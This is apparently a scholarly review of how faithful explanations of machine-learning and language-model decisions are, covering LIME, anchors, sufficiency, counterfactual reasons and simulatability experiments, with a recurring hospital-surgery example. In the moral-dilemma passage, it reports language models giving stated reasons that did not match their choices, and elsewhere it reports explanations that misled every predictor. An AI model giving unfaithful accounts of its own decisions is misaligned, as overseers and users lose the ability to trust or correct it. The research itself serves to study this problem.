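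Another approach represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that people use in similar ways have similar embeddings, so "frail" can be close to "weak". But people also use "frail" and "robust" in similar sentences, so words with similar embeddings may not have similar meanings. Two notes can also mean nearly the same thing to a doctor but differ in the one detail the system relies on.

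*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that locality depends on more than geometry, because choosing a neighbourhood means assuming that certain altered cases can stand in for the nearby counterfactuals people care about. If a patient asks "What if I were fitter?", records with a random mixture of ages and illnesses are poor stand-ins, even if they are close by some distance formula.

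Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping cases by how much worse the model's prediction for each case becomes without each feature, instead of by the values of the features. In one test, their model added up two features when a "switch" feature was negative and two other features when it was positive. Grouping the cases by feature values split them first on a feature that the model never used, while grouping them by the effect of removing each feature split them first on the switch. A hospital system could similarly have urgency as its switch, and might use frailty and age for planned operations but bleeding and blood pressure for emergencies.

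This approach can wrongly group cases in which the same feature has opposite effects. Suppose frailty counted against surgery in planned operations and in favour of it in emergencies. Frailty would matter equally in both groups, so a measure that ignores direction would merge them. Amoukou and Brunel describe a similar failure and suggest adding the direction of each effect. Their measure also depends on the model's behaviour, so a tester can't set it before running the model. The tester could still use some patients to define the groups and keep others for the test.

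### Scope as a condition

LIME's neighbourhood has no boundary and isn't included in the explanation, so a reader who sees a coefficient of −0.4 for frailty can't tell which other patients it applies to.

*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defined coverage as how often people think they can predict a model's behaviour, and precision as how often they are right when they try. *Anchors* (2018), by the same authors, built both properties into the explanation itself. An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the model's decision, whatever happens to the features it leaves out. In one example, a model judged whether film reviews were positive. LIME's explanation of "This movie is not bad" gave "not" a positive influence, which a reader might wrongly apply to a review containing "not good". The anchor was "not" and "bad" together, so the reader knows that the rule doesn't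 apply if either word is missing.

A rule A is an anchor for a case x if x meets its conditions and

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A ) ≥ τ

The left-hand side is the rule's precision, the probability that the model makes the same decision for a case z as for x, given that z meets the rule's conditions. The threshold τ is the lowest precision the user will accept, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it at 0.95. Coverage is the probability that a case meets the conditions.

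The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. The program tests each candidate on altered cases that meet it and keeps the ten best. It continues testing until a rule passes the threshold with enough statistical confidence. Among the rules that pass, it picks the one with the widest coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME and anchors with simulated users on three datasets (income, reoffending and loans), using three kinds of model for each. One simulated user applied each LIME explanation to every new case, however dissimilar, and was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. Another predicted only when an anchor's rule applied, and was right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time. The anchors covered 1.1% to 28.6% of cases, so this user usually made no prediction.

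Another simulated user applied LIME only when its answer was confident enough. Ribeiro and colleagues tuned the confidence cutoff to match the precision of anchors, and neither method then had consistently wider coverage. But they needed the correct answers to tune it, and the best cutoff ranged from 67% to 91%. LIME's explanations therefore contained enough information to predict some other cases correctly, but a real user could not tell from them which ones.

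Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. In one task, the students predicted a model's answers to questions about a picture and could say "I don't know". After seeing one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 71.5% of the questions and got 57.5% of those right. After one anchor, they made predictions for 31.9% and got 93.0% right. With no explanation, they got 61.5% right, so in this task LIME made them more confident and slightly less accurate. On the income data, however, after two explanations, students got 89.9% of their predictions right with LIME and 87.4% with anchors.

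An anchor's precision depends on the altered cases used to measure it. To find out why a model labelled a picture "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the dog and covered the rest of the picture with other images. The model still labelled the dog a beagle when it was underwater or had a human body. A rule can be less precise for ordinary photographs than for these altered pictures.

Dasgupta and Frost instead define their measures over the cases that a system will meet in practice. Consistency is the probability that another case *given the same explanation* gets the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that another case *of which the explanation is true* gets the same decision, even if the system explained that case differently. Writing e(x) for the explanation of x, they are

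consistency: Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency: Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) is true of x′ )

For example, suppose a hospital has 100 frail patients. The system advises against surgery for 90 of them and gives frailty as the reason. It advises surgery for the other ten, who are emergencies, and gives bleeding as the reason. Every patient whose explanation was "frailty" got the same advice, so consistency is perfect. But only 90 of the 100 frail patients got that advice, so sufficiency is 0.90. A surgeon who meets a new frail patient needs to know the sufficiency, because the system has not yet explained that patient's case.

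Sufficiency is the same as an anchor's precision, measured on real cases. It has no built-in measure of similarity, so unless the explanation states a scope, an explanation that cites "frail" is also tested on the frail 30-year-old with a gunshot wound. Dasgupta and Frost don't assess LIME for sufficiency because it is often unclear when one of LIME's formulas applies to another case.

Distance can also define an explanation's scope. Some tools explain a refusal by showing the closest case that the model would accept. If that case is at distance r from the refused case, the model must also refuse every case closer than r. This scope is exact, so a tester can check it, but a patient may find it hard to judge distances in a space of fifty features.

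Sufficiency depends on which cases the software receives, so an explanation can become less faithful even if the software stays the same. Dasgupta and Frost give the example of an animal-recognition program whose explanations could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They also split a set of income records into two groups, one with more high earners than the other, and measured the consistency of four explanation methods. Anchors scored highest in one group, with 0.934, and SHAP scored highest in the other, with 0.885. A hospital that begins to admit more emergency patients would therefore have to test its software's explanations again.

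### Changes that reverse the decision

Anchors and sufficiency can test only part of what the frailty explanation implies. They measure whether the system also refuses other frail patients, but not whether it approves the operation for the much less frail 84-year-old, because "frail" isn't true of that patient. "Frail" would get a perfect sufficiency score even if the system refused everyone.

Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties, or axioms, that an explanation of what would change a decision might have. They prove which of these an explanation can have together and derive five types of explanation, two global and three local.

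A *global necessary reason* is something that every case with a given decision has in common. In the program that plans outings, hot weather is a global necessary reason for choosing the beach, because the program never chooses the beach in other weather. Choosing the mountains has no such reason, since the program chooses them for climbers in mild weather and for skiers in freezing weather.

A *local necessary reason* is a feature of a particular case for which any other value would change the decision if the rest of the case stayed the same. Suppose the program chooses the mountains for a climber in mild weather, but would choose the beach if the weather were hot and the cinema if it were freezing. "Mild" is necessary in this case, although it isn't necessary for the mountains in general. The explanation "you're going to the mountains because it's mild" would be wrong for the skier.

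The other three types concern something absent. A *global sufficient reason* is a set of values that always rules out a decision, as hot weather rules out the mountains. A *sceptical sufficient reason* does the same but contains only values that the case at hand lacks. A *credulous sufficient reason* has to rule out the decision in only one case. For example, the program sends someone whose hobby is reading to the cinema in freezing weather, but would send them to the mountains if their hobby were skiing. Skiing doesn't always rule out the cinema, though, because the program also sends skiers there in mild weather.

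According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing tools that explain decisions by altering cases give credulous reasons. These include tools that look for the closest altered case and tools that accept any altered case within a set distance, which Amgoud and Cooper call Lewisian. Such a tool may correctly report that the patient would have got surgery with a frailty score of 3, even if the system would still have refused at a score of 2. Hitchcock and Woodward's requirement was stricter because it applied to all relevant changes within a neighbourhood.

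Amgoud and Cooper prove that tools cannot always give local necessary reasons, although it would be better if they did. No method can always give an answer, cite only features that the case has, and guarantee that any change to those features alters the decision. For the reader in freezing weather, for example, changing only the weather to mild, or only the hobby to climbing, leaves the decision at the cinema. Changing both can also leave it there, because the program sends a skier in mild weather to the cinema too. A truthful method would have to report that this decision has no necessary reason.

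Whether frailty is a necessary reason also depends on how the record describes it. If the record contains only "frail" or "not frail", frailty is necessary if switching between them reverses the system's advice. If the record scores frailty from 1 to 9, a score of 8 is not a necessary reason by Amgoud and Cooper's definition if the system still advises against surgery at 7, even if it would advise surgery at any score below 5.

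*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* introduced VERDICT, a system with a guarantee about this kind of change. The paper presents it as an alternative to the clinical trial matchers that often still rejected a patient after an edit had removed the stated reason. In VERDICT, language models only translate the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements. A separate program, called a solver, works out whether the patient meets the requirements. For a rejected patient, it also finds the pivotal conditions, the smallest set of facts that would have to change for the patient to become eligible.

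The theorem behind the system concerns an ideal decision-maker that takes the requirements y, a case x and a set of policies Π for filling in missing information. It returns a decision d and pivotal conditions δ. Let x* be the same case with the smallest change that makes δ no longer hold, and let d* be the decision about x*. Then

d* ≠ d

Changing the pivotal conditions always reverses the decision. This follows almost directly from the definition of pivotal conditions, so the difficult part is building a system that meets the definition.

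The guarantee depends on the requirements and policies staying the same. All the pivotal conditions also have to change together, because a patient who is too old and has poor kidney function remains ineligible if only the kidneys improve. Finally, the change has to be large enough. If a trial requires a kidney score of at least 60, raising a patient's score from 40 to 50 changes the record but not the decision.

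The most important assumption is that the translation is correct, because VERDICT's guarantee covers the logical statements and not the original text. If a language model misreads the record, the solver will reason correctly from false statements about the patient. In a test on 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT disagreed with the official answer in 59. Misreadings of the text caused ten of these disagreements, and another 31 arose because VERDICT and the official answers treated missing information differently. The test measured whether the decisions were correct, not whether the explanations were faithful.

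Even with a perfect translation, the theorem covers only the change it describes. As with Lewis's counterfactuals, a further change could alter the decision again.

### Precision and coverage in a worked example

The following numbers are invented. A hospital tests the explanation "refused because frail" on 80 other patients. Forty are similar to the original patient because they are over 75, have the same illness and are considering the same planned operation. The other forty are dissimilar and include emergencies and much younger people. An observer uses the explanation to predict refusal for frail patients and surgery for much fitter ones. The predictions are right for 36 of the 40 similar patients and 22 of the 40 dissimilar ones.

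If the explanation applies only to similar patients, its precision is 36/40, or 0.90, and its coverage is 40/80, or 0.50. If someone reads it as a general rule, its coverage rises to 1 and its precision falls to 58/80, or 0.725. This adds 22 correct predictions and 18 wrong ones, so the observer is right for 55% of dissimilar patients, slightly better than chance.

The hospital can raise the precision by narrowing the scope further:

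| Scope of the explanation | Patients covered | Correct predictions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 80 | 58 | 0.725 | 1.00 |
| Similar patients | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Similar patients within two years of the same age | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| As above, with the same heart function and the same medicines | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| The original patient only | 0 | 0 | none to measure | 0 |

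In the last two rows, the explanation never fails but answers fewer questions, so Hitchcock and Woodward would consider it less deep.

A narrow scope also makes precision harder to measure. An explanation that is right for only 70% of cases would still get five out of five about 17% of the time, so the perfect score in the fourth row is weak evidence of high precision.

Real explanations show the same pattern. Dasgupta and Frost explained a model's prediction that a 38-year-old man working in farming or fishing earned no more than $50,000 a year. With a precision threshold of 0.5, the anchor applied to 7,438 other records and was right about 95% of them. With a threshold of 0.95, it applied to only 1,690 and was right about 98%. Raising the precision by three percentage points cut the coverage by more than three quarters. One condition in the stricter rule was a limit on a survey weight,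 roughly the number of people a census record represents. The model may have used that number, but nobody would consider it a reason for someone's income.

Near a decision boundary, an anchor may need many conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record reversed the prediction, so his anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age, education and type of job. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be more informative in such a case, although people may apply it too widely.

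At the extreme, a rule that repeats every detail of a case always counts as an anchor. Dasgupta and Frost tested a version of this on film reviews, using a method that highlighted every word as the explanation. By their definitions the method was perfectly faithful, because no other review matched any of its explanations, so none could prove one wrong. They estimated its faithfulness as zero, however, because they had designed the estimate to give no credit to explanations that appear only once. They also proved that, for methods like this, no finite sample can always distinguish a perfectly faithful method from one that is right half the time.

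Anchors avoid needless narrowing by fixing a precision threshold and then searching for the widest scope that meets it, but someone still has to choose the threshold. A surgeon who uses the explanation to decide which patients to refer may want a precision of 0.95, while a researcher looking for patterns might accept 0.80. Reports of precision should also include coverage, since the 0.90 in the example means little unless the reader knows it applies to half the patients.

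A single figure for precision can also hide a difference between the two kinds of prediction. Suppose 24 of the 40 similar patients are frail and 16 are much fitter. The system refuses surgery to 23 of the frail patients and advises it for 13 of the fitter ones, so 36 of the 40 predictions are correct, a precision of 0.90. A test of sufficiency uses only the frail patients and gives 0.96. A test of whether greater fitness reverses the advice uses only the fitter patients and gives 0.81, which is the relevant figure for a patient who asks, "What if I were fitter?"

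Finally, an observer might have predicted well without any explanation. In this example the system refuses 26 of the 40 similar patients, so someone who always guessed "refused" would be right 65% of the time, compared with 90% using the explanation. If the system had refused 36 of them, always guessing "refused" would have been as accurate as using the explanation. Normalized simulatability gain, a measure used in experiments with language models, accounts for this by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation.

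## Experiments in which an observer predicts the model's answers on similar cases

In the invented hospital test, an observer who read the explanation predicted the system's advice for similar patients better than one who always guessed "refused". Researchers have run tests like this on real language models to measure what they call counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict a model's answers on altered cases. The model that gives the explanations is the reference model. The observer, which can be a person or another language model, is the predictor.

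### How the test developed

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict the answer it explains. This is hard to test because many explanations reveal the answer. An observer who reads "an operation would be a bad idea because this patient is frail" can repeat the system's advice without learning how the system reached it.

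Hase and colleagues trained a language model as the observer and had it guess the answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. They counted an explanation as leaking the answer if the observer could guess the answer from it alone. They then measured how much adding the explanation to the question improved the observer's guesses, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two results. A simple average over all explanations would have given the non-leaking ones little weight, because by their estimate about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in the other leaked the answer.

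This test covers only the case that the model has already explained, so it can't show whether the explanation holds for the next patient. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the test to altered cases. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon in it, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. From that explanation, a reader would expect GPT-4 to also say that pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, but it didn't match GPT-4's answer to a very similar question.

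Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision and generality:

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

generality = 1 − average α(x′, x″)

C* is the set of altered cases for which the explanation implies an answer. For each case x′ in C*, h(x′) is the answer the observer infers and o(x′) is the answer the model gives. Precision is the share of these cases in which the two answers match. The function α measures how similar two altered cases are, and generality is higher when the cases in C* are less similar to each other. "Humans do not consume meat" scores higher on generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it has implications for a wider variety of questions.

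Generality compares the altered cases with one another, not with the original, so it doesn't measure how far from the original an explanation still works. Local counterfactual faithfulness also doesn't require high generality. An explanation that applied only to elderly patients awaiting a particular operation would have low generality but could still be fully faithful in this sense.

On yes/no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. It also means that training a model to give explanations people like may not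 make the explanations more accurate.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret, however, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers would have done without the explanations. Some of the altered questions, which language models wrote, were also very different from the original. One was the question about the pea and the dollar bill, whose weight the hummingbird explanation never mentioned. Chen and colleagues told observers to fill such gaps with their own general knowledge, but acknowledged that the model's beliefs might differ. If a model treats pigs as non-omnivores, its answer about pigs can be fully consistent with its explanation and still differ from what observers predict. Questions less similar to the original tend to leave more of these gaps.

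### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues designed their experiment to deal with both problems. They tested 18 models from five families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3) in January 2026. Six of their seven datasets contained records about people, which they turned into short descriptions with a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

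Mayne and colleagues had the reference model answer a question and explain its answer. A predictor then saw that question, the answer and a second, similar question, and predicted the reference model's answer to the second one. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. They used five language models as predictors and averaged the results.

The experiment used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The two records in a pair differed in at most two features. Ages and other numbers were grouped into bands, so two heart patients aged 41 and 49 counted as the same age. Both records came from the dataset, because edited records can describe impossible people. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier editing method on breast cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at forty or later. The moral dilemmas have no fixed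 list of features, so the two questions in each of those pairs involved the same types of characters in different numbers.

The score is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the improvement in predictors' accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. For Qwen 3 32B, predictors were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. They gained about 10 percentage points out of a possible 29, for a score of 35.6%.

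Every model had a positive score, ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also a small model. Scores rose with size in the Qwen 3 family, but the companies' largest closed models did no better than middling open ones. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. Explanations improved predictions by 11.9 percentage points when models reported high confidence, compared with 4.5 when they reported low confidence, which was rare. However, the high-confidence answers were correct less often, at 57% against 68%. A hospital might therefore treat a system's low confidence as a warning about its explanation, even if it doesn't help surgeons judge the advice.

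Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a language model's answer can vary from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues ran two reference models many times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always picked the model's most common answer, which was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' explanations, the actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, less than half of what was achievable.

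When the reference model kept the same answer, predictors without the explanation wrongly predicted a different one in 17.2% to 38.8% of cases, depending on the predictor. Perhaps they treated any difference between two similar records as relevant to the answer. With the explanation, the range was 11.8% to 20.4%. Part of the gain therefore came from reducing these false predictions of change, and an explanation might do that just by making the first answer look well founded.

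The two strongest predictors had fewer errors to correct and gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Normalizing with the formula above narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The two strongest scored about 23% and 24%, and the others between 33% and 36%. An NSG therefore depends on the observers as well as the explanation, and a surgeon who has worked with the system for a year might get less from the same explanation than a newcomer.

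### What happens as the cases grow less similar

Mayne and colleagues' most direct evidence on locality comes from another experiment, in which they varied how much the two records could differ. They used Qwen 3 32B as the reference model, with four predictors, and left out the moral dilemmas. From each of the other six datasets, they drew 500 pairs that differed in at most one feature, 500 that differed in at most three, and 500 that differed in at most five.

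The normalized gain from explanations fell at each step, from records that differed in a single feature to records that could differ in five. Mayne and colleagues had expected this, since they regard an explanation as information about the model's decisions near a given input. Explanations still helped with prediction at the larger distances.

The true decline is probably steeper, because the widest group contained pairs that differed in up to five features. It therefore included some close pairs, which would have raised its average.

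The reason the gain fell is less clear. For the frail 30-year-old with the gunshot wound, a predictor who knows why the system refused the 84-year-old might correctly decide that the explanation doesn't apply and make the same prediction as it would have without it. The gain would then be zero. Or the predictor might apply the explanation and wrongly expect a refusal, which would make the gain negative. Either could lower the average. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to count how often explanations turned correct predictions into incorrect ones at each distance.

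On the weaker reading of the requirement, an explanation only has to be right about similar cases, so only the gain at short distances matters, and it was the highest of the three. On the stronger reading, nobody may use an explanation where it doesn't hold, so people need to know where it starts to mislead them. Testing three distances on one model isn't enough to locate that point.

The measure of distance is also crude, because it counts differing features and ignores how much each one matters to the model. In the breast cancer dataset, the degree of malignancy affected the models' answers more than any other feature. A patient who differs only in degree of malignancy may therefore be less similar, for predicting the answer, than one who differs in three features that the model ignores. Five differences are also a larger share of the features in the diabetes records, which have eight,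 than in the heart disease records, which have thirteen.

The original records may also have differed between the three groups. A record entered the test only if it had enough neighbours within the chosen distance, with a mix of true outcomes. Fewer records can meet that condition when neighbours are allowed to differ in only one feature, so that group may have contained more typical people, and the model's answers about them may be easier to explain.

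### Explanations that misled every predictor

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still mislead in individual cases. Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading by this definition, with the highest rates among the smallest models. The label is a little too strong, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation and cases in which the reference model's answer happened to vary. Even so, disagreement among observers would give no warning of these errors.

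In the gender-swap dilemma, one of these cases, GPT-5.2 dropped its principle of inaction once the men and women had changed places. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason and made the same reversal. Both models chose the option that killed the men each time, so a preference for sparing women would explain their choices better than the stated principle does. But each model answered each version only once, so the reversals could be random variation.

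Repeated runs would also help evaluate explanations in which the model describes its choice as arbitrary. On another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was picking an option arbitrarily because the outcomes were equivalent. That may have been accurate, but one answer to one altered question can't confirm it, and a predictor who believed it could only guess the answer to that question.

The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used ordinary, relevant facts than how they used race, sex or age. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age, but they were about one and a half times as common when the people differed in education. In the breast cancer dataset, the feature with the largest effect was whether the patient had received radiation therapy, which made highly misleading explanations 1.8 times as common.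 Hidden prejudice does not account for most of the misleading explanations, so an auditor who looked only for it would miss many of the failures.

The average score varied widely by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations of their moral choices made predictions less accurate. Predictors made about 30% more errors with Gemma 3 12B's explanations of these choices than without them. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent, and the scores were again low, at 9.4% and 2.9%.

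The evidence that models explain themselves worst on ethical subjects is thin, because the datasets differ in difficulty and in the variety of their features, and the pairs of moral dilemmas followed a different rule from the rest. If the difference is real, it may arise because developers train models to give respectable reasons. It is safer to conclude that we can infer little about one subject from a good score on another, so a hospital can't rely on a published average for its own kind of patient.

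### Small changes that alter the answer

In all of these tests, the model chose from a few set answers. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer texts, where nobody can predict the exact wording. They split each explanation into separate points and checked how many reappeared in the model's response to an altered case. For example, if a model explained that a news summary should include the key event, its summary of a different article should include that article's key event.

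They compared news summaries with medical suggestions, in which the model advised someone who described their symptoms. Student annotators checked the results for GPT-4 Turbo. The ranges cover explanations that the model wrote before its response and explanations that it wrote afterwards:

| Task | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81–0.89 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.51–0.59 | 0.20–0.26 |

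The medical cases had lower generality than the news articles, meaning they were more alike, yet the explanations were less often right about them. Closeness alone evidently doesn't make an explanation reliable. Limpijankit and colleagues illustrate why with a person who sometimes has chest pain during exercise. A model might suggest exercising less intensely and warming up properly. If the person adds that they recently started taking a supplement with a lot of caffeine, the model might instead tell them to stop taking it. The symptoms are the same and the two messages share most of their words, but the extra sentence changes the advice. Lewis's counterfactuals follow the same pattern, since a prediction that is true of the closest cases can fail once someone adds a condition.

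The contrast between the two tasks comes partly from the design. Limpijankit and colleagues instructed the model to explain its summaries in abstract terms and its medical suggestions in specific ones, which largely determines which explanations have higher generality. They also had no comparison without explanations. Most people would expect a news summary to include the key event whether or not the model said so, so the precision of 0.89 partly reflects predictions they could have made without the explanation.

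The test itself was also less reliable for the medical explanations. The language model that split the explanations into points did so correctly for 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma", a suspected cause, as a symptom. Such errors probably account for some of the low precision. However, when the researchers had the model write its response from its original explanation, precision rose to 1.00, so responses that followed the explanation could pass the test. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain a skill, such as summarizing, better than they explain answers that draw on a large store of knowledge, as in the frail patient's case.

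### Tests with people

Surgeons and patients read a hospital system's explanations, so it matters whether explanations help people as much as they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered general-knowledge questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

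That is a gain of about 5% by the NSG formula, well below the lowest score Mayne and colleagues recorded with language models as predictors. It amounts to roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. The volunteers also predicted the answers without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the gain. GPT-4 is an old model and the questions differed in kind, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it was large and accuracy did not rise to match.

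The volunteers' notes show how an explanation can mislead. One volunteer read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this note as an example of people abandoning a correct first guess because of a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't determine the model's answer. Volunteers did better when the explanation stated a criterion and the altered question was clearly about that criterion.

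The volunteers did worst on questions that changed a condition in order to reverse the answer. One original question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 said no, partly because the shapes and weights are different. The altered question supposed that the Oscars had been modified to match the pins in size, shape and weight. On questions of this type, volunteers were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than tossing a coin. Either GPT-4 often kept its answer after the obstacle was removed, or the volunteers failed to expect a change, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures. These questions resemble that of the patient who asks "What if I were fitter?", so the result is discouraging for the way patients would most like to use an explanation.

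Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors and found much larger gains, but most of the improvement came from answering more questions. These predictors could decline to guess, and the main score counted that as an error. In one typical comparison, the stronger predictor, GPT-4.1, worked with explanations that GPT-4 had written before answering:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
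|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it guessed | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct, out of its guesses | 86.0% | 88.1% |

The middle row shows an apparent gain of 15 percentage points, but the last row shows that the guesses themselves improved by only about 2. The explanation greatly increased coverage and barely changed precision. A predictor that makes more guesses of the same quality is more useful, but the increase may only mean that explanations made the predictor more willing to guess, much as they made the volunteers more confident. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by having their predictors answer every question.

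### A true cause or a useful hint

An explanation can improve an observer's predictions without naming what produced the model's answer. It may contain facts that help with any question on the subject, or mention something that accompanies the real cause, as the walking frame accompanied frailty. One way to check this is to test whether the explanation improves predictions just as much for a model that didn't write it.

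In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a predictor guess how three small open models would answer a second question about the same Wikipedia passage. When the predictor saw the step-by-step reasoning that Meta's Llama 3 8B had written before its first answer, the share of Llama's second answers it predicted exactly rose by 24.0 percentage points. The average gain was 18.2 points when it used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

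One of Hong and Roth's examples suggests why the reasoning helped the predictor. The altered question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, the predictor answered 1890. With the reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, the predictor correctly expected the model to say that the question had no answer. Any competent reader of the passage would have said the same. In Hong and Roth's general description of the experiment, the predictor sees the passage, but the prompts they print leave it out. If the predictor never saw the passage, the reasoning may have helped mainly by supplying content from it that all three models had read.

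Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with their closer pairs. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and used predictors unrelated to the model that wrote the explanation. A model's own explanations produced a higher NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Other models' explanations still provided roughly nine tenths of the gain.

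One pair of explanations illustrates that small advantage. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her having only just joined the company, while Sonnet 4.5's stressed her low pay and entry-level position, given her age and degree. In the altered case, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay and Sonnet 4.5 that she would leave, as their own explanations implied. All five predictors were right when they used each model's own explanation and wrong when they used the other's, a result that a general hint about why people leave jobs could not have produced.

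The other nine tenths is harder to interpret. It could come from general help, such as correcting the predictors' tendency to expect change, or from different models giving the same answer for the same reason. If every model relies heavily on blood sugar when predicting diabetes, an explanation by any of them that cites blood sugar will be true of them all. The comparison therefore gives a rough minimum for how much the explanations reveal about a particular model, but it can't show how much of the rest comes from true causes and how much from hints.

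Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information a model can access about itself that outsiders lack. They point out that the advantage also appears in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out any reasoning before they answer and so have no hidden reasoning to draw on. A less striking possibility is that the same training led a model both to weigh length of service heavily and to mention it when discussing employees, without the model inspecting its own decision. Local counterfactual faithfulness doesn't depend on which account is right.

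It matters whether the stated factor is the real cause of the model's answer. A factor that only accompanies the cause is still useful to a surgeon as long as the two occur together, as they usually do in real records. Those records are realistic, but a test that draws its pairs from a hospital's files will rarely include a frail patient without a walking frame. Matton and colleagues' method of changing one factor at a time can separate such a factor from the cause, though it creates some impossible patients.

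A related problem is that pairs differing in two features can't show which feature changed the model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted that a black, divorced woman with the same job, education and hours earned less. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, and it misled the predictors. To find out whether the model responded to race, to divorce or to the combination, someone would have to change one and leave the other the same.

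## Experiments that change one stated factor at a time

Changing one factor at a time could show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had responded to race or to marital status. It can also test the factor that an explanation names. A tester can change that factor to see whether the decision changes, or hold it fixed and vary the rest of the case to see whether the decision stays the same. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) calls a factor necessary if changing it would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing other information would preserve the output.

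Each test checks one half of the claim that the system advised against surgery because the 84-year-old is frail. The first changes the frailty to check whether the system would recommend the operation for a much fitter patient, which is what the patient wants to know. The surgeon wants to know whether the system would also advise against surgery for other frail patients, such as one with a stronger heart, so the second test keeps the frailty and varies the other factors.

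A system can pass one test and fail the other. A system that refuses everyone over eighty fails the first test and passes the second. One that refuses only patients who are frail and also have a weak heart passes the first but fails the second, because a stronger heart would also change its advice. In the second test, the rest of the case may vary only within the neighbourhood, so changing the planned operation to an emergency would be unfair.

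### From inserted words to shifts in probability

Early versions of the test changed single words. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained a program to insert words that would change a language model's answer, then checked whether the model's new explanation mentioned them. In one example, the model read about a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and had to decide whether this implied, contradicted or left open the description "a tall person in a suit". It chose "left open". When the program inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradicted", but it explained that a man is not a tall person and didn't mention the word "blue".

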